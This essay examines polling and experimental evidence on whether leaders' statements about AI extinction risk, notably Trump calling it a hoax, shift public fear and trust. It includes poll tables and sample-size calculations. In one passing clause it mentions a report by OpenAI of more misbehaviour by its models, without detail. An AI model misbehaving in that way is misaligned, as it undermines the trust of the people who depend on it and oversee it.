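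President Jimmy Carter responded differently to public fear in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area. On 1 April Carter, who had worked on nuclear technology in the navy, toured the plant's control room in protective overshoes. He told residents that the governor might still ask them to take further precautions, and urged them to follow any instructions calmly. His visit suggested that the area was safe enough to enter, but he did not promise that the danger was over, so what he said would still have been true if conditions had worsened.

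Officials had feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, but on the day of Carter's visit, engineers concluded that it could not. People often credit the visit with calming the area, but we can't know how much of the relief came from the visit and how much from the engineers' finding. The visit also did not obviously help public support for nuclear power. In polls by CBS and the New York Times, approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent just after the accident.

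The extinction claim is an unusual case for this guidance because, if it came true, nobody would be left to blame Trump for having called it a hoax. He is more likely to lose trust after a smaller disaster, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. He could fairly say that he meant something else by robots taking over, but frightened voters may not care about the distinction. Andy Burnham took the opposite risk when he said that AI was at a "tipping point". If nothing much happens, people may take his next warning less seriously.

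### Experiments with statements about AI

The best way to learn how a leader's answer affects fear and trust would be to show it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with a leader's dismissal of the risk of human extinction from AI. The closest experiments tested other messages or other speakers.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist that was either positive or negative about AI's effect on the environment. The fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely impact on a scale from −100 to 100.

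| Message read | Change in rating of AI's impact on the environment | Change in rating of AI's impact on humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | +1.8 (could easily be chance) |
| Negative | −29.4 | −10.5 |

Bad news about energy use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, but good news about energy didn't make them more hopeful. If leaders' statements work the same way, reassurance will have less effect than the warnings it is meant to counter. However, Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two news texts were not well matched. The positive one was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies more generally and so was more likely to affect people's wider views.

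It made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The speaker could still matter when it is a party leader, because people vote for or against party leaders.

The Institute for Family Studies asked American voters whether they agreed with quotations from Pope Leo, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, Trump's adviser David Sacks, Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 60 per cent agreed with the Pope that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 per cent agreed with Hawley that AI works against working people. Andreessen's statement drew the least agreement. But the five statements were quite different, and hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, so the results don't show how much the Pope himself influenced the answers. To measure that, researchers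 would have to attribute his words to Andreessen for half of the respondents.

### How Americans rated Trump's handling of AI

Without an experiment, the best available evidence is what Americans told pollsters before and after Trump's replies. One poll looks like a reaction to them. The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) was published on 14 September, the day Trump phoned Jensen Huang on stage and called the fear a hoax. It found that 23 per cent of Americans thought he had handled AI well and 57 per cent thought he had handled it poorly. The next day, ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* cited the figures as a sign that Americans didn't necessarily agree with him.

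The people in the poll could not have been reacting to the call. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) appeared at 6:58 a.m. in Los Angeles, where Huang was due on stage that day, and CNN had already discussed the results on air by then. The interviews probably took place much earlier. Amherst Indy reports that the university surveyed 1,000 people about Trump and the war in Iran from 21 to 26 August. The AI questions also went to 1,000 people and seem to come from the same survey. If so, respondents answered them almost two weeks before Coxon resigned.

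The poll is more useful as a baseline. According to Asia Today's *트럼프 지지율 33% 집권 2기 최저치…이란 전쟁 지지율 29% 불과*, the share who thought Trump handled AI poorly had risen by 7 points since the university's March survey, which also had 1,000 respondents. The margin of error on a change between two samples of that size is about 4.4 points, so Trump's rating on AI was probably already getting worse before his September remarks about hoaxes. Comparing March with November would risk blaming those remarks for a decline that began earlier.

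| Interviews in 2026 | Poll | Who answered | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 March | UMass Poll | US adults | About 25% | 50% |
| Probably 21–26 August | UMass Poll | US adults | 23% | 57% |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* (2026) | Likely voters | 19% | 52% |
| October | AP-NORC (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*) | US adults | Not reported | 67% |
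| November | Reuters/Ipsos (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*) | Registered voters | 26% | 56% |

Most Americans disapproved in every poll since August, but the polls don't show a trend. The negative share went from 57 per cent to 52, then 67, then 56, and opinion is unlikely to have swung that much in three months. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups. They may also have treated people without an opinion differently, which matters because 29 per cent of the likely voters polled in mid-September were not sure.

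That September poll, *Trump and AI*, is the most informative about Trump's own side. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in the two days after the call to Huang. The published results do not name its sponsor. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Eighteen per cent disapproved of the policy, and 42 per cent, the largest group, were not sure. Zaller's theory would predict many "not sure" answers soon after a leader takes a position, because much of his audience has not yet heard it or worked out what it implies.

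Republicans also disagreed with the direction many of them thought Trump was taking on AI. Seventy-three per cent told the pollster that safety should come first and 18 per cent said innovation, but 42 per cent thought Trump put innovation first and 28 per cent thought he put safety first.

Reuters/Ipsos asked a more direct question in the poll that ended on 5 October. Fifty-seven per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or had not taken them seriously at all. A third of Republicans agreed. According to CNA, 54 per cent said the same about Congress, even though its members had said many different things about AI and some had proposed banning superintelligence. If Trump's statements, including the word "hoax", had done him great damage, one would expect a gap wider than three points. Voters may have thought that Washington as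 a whole was doing too little.

Americans had doubts before September as well. In a CBS News (2026) poll that May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 47 per cent had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 44 per cent had at least some. The October poll had no earlier result for the same question, so nobody can say whether Trump's replies made this distrust worse.

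### Whether Republicans became less afraid

If Trump's cue worked, fear should have fallen among Republicans, or at least risen less than among other people. Two polls appear to show a large fall, with Republicans going from more worried than average to less. In a Fox News poll from around 1 March 2026, 58 per cent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 per cent of all voters and 61 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. By October, only 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, against 40 per cent of Democrats, according to The Pulse of NH.

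But those polls measured different things. A person can be very concerned that machines will take control and still doubt that they will kill everyone. Conservatives who distrust technology companies or the government may find a loss of control especially easy to imagine. YouGov's repeated question about the end of humanity is a better measure of fear of extinction, and conservatives' answers to it have barely changed since 2023.

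The polls taken within days of the call don't show an immediate split either. CBS found that views did not closely follow party, and in Politico's poll the left and the right were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed more on policy, with 58 per cent of the left and 44 per cent of the right wanting a pause in AI development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

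Some of the party gap had opened long before September. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats' views had become much less favourable and Republicans' more favourable, according to The Washington Times (2026), which noted that the shift came with a new administration that promoted AI. The underlying survey found that 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology might be reassuring some people in his party. If leaders did influence the gap, two years of support for AI may have had more effect than one week of dismissals.

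Comparing Republicans over time can also mislead. If some Republicans who were frightened of AI got so annoyed with Trump that they began to call themselves independents, the remaining Republicans would be less afraid on average, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Politico's pollsters avoided this by grouping people by their 2024 vote, which can't change.

### What the polls could have missed

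A poll of 1,200 people might include about 400 Republicans. Suppose that two such polls ask the same question, one before Trump's remarks and one after, and that about half of Republicans say they are worried. The margin of error on the change is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points.

If Trump had really reduced worry among Republicans by 5 points, two polls of this size would produce a statistically significant fall only about 29 per cent of the time. They would miss the effect in the other 71 per cent. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, which for a 5-point change requires

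2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change from about 50 per cent, two polls would each need about 1,570 Republicans. Real polls need somewhat more, because weighting the answers to match the population adds to the error. Even the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, with 3,526 registered voters, probably had fewer than 1,570 Republicans. The small differences that pollsters found among Republicans in September are therefore compatible with either no effect or a fairly important one.

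Larger samples would help show that opinion changed, but not why. In the four weeks between Trump's first answer to reporters and the end of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI reported more misbehaviour by its models, the King gave his speech, and six companies signed the accord. Any of these might have changed how worried people were. There was also no comparison group, since everyone who followed the news could hear Trump's remarks along with everything else. People who missed them would make a poor one because they probably pay less attention to politics in general.

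Politico's pollsters may already have data that would narrow the period down. They were interviewing people when Trump phoned Huang on 14 September, so they could compare people who answered just before the call with those who answered just after. Little else would have changed within a few hours. But people who answer a survey in the morning may differ from those who answer in the evening, and with 2,064 respondents, each group would include too few Republicans to detect a modest effect.

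An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign people to read Trump's statement that the whole thing is a hoax, his remark that "we have to be careful", the same words attributed to an unnamed official, or nothing about AI. They would then ask everyone how likely they thought extinction was, how much they worried about it and how much they trusted the president. If only Republicans became calmer, and only when they saw Trump's name, that would be good evidence of a party cue. If people who had never heard of the extinction claim became more worried after reading that it was a hoax, the denial would have spread the fear.

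To measure how much trust Trump would lose by being wrong, the researchers would need to return to the same people after the next serious AI incident. They could then compare those who had read the word "hoax" with those who had read his call for care.
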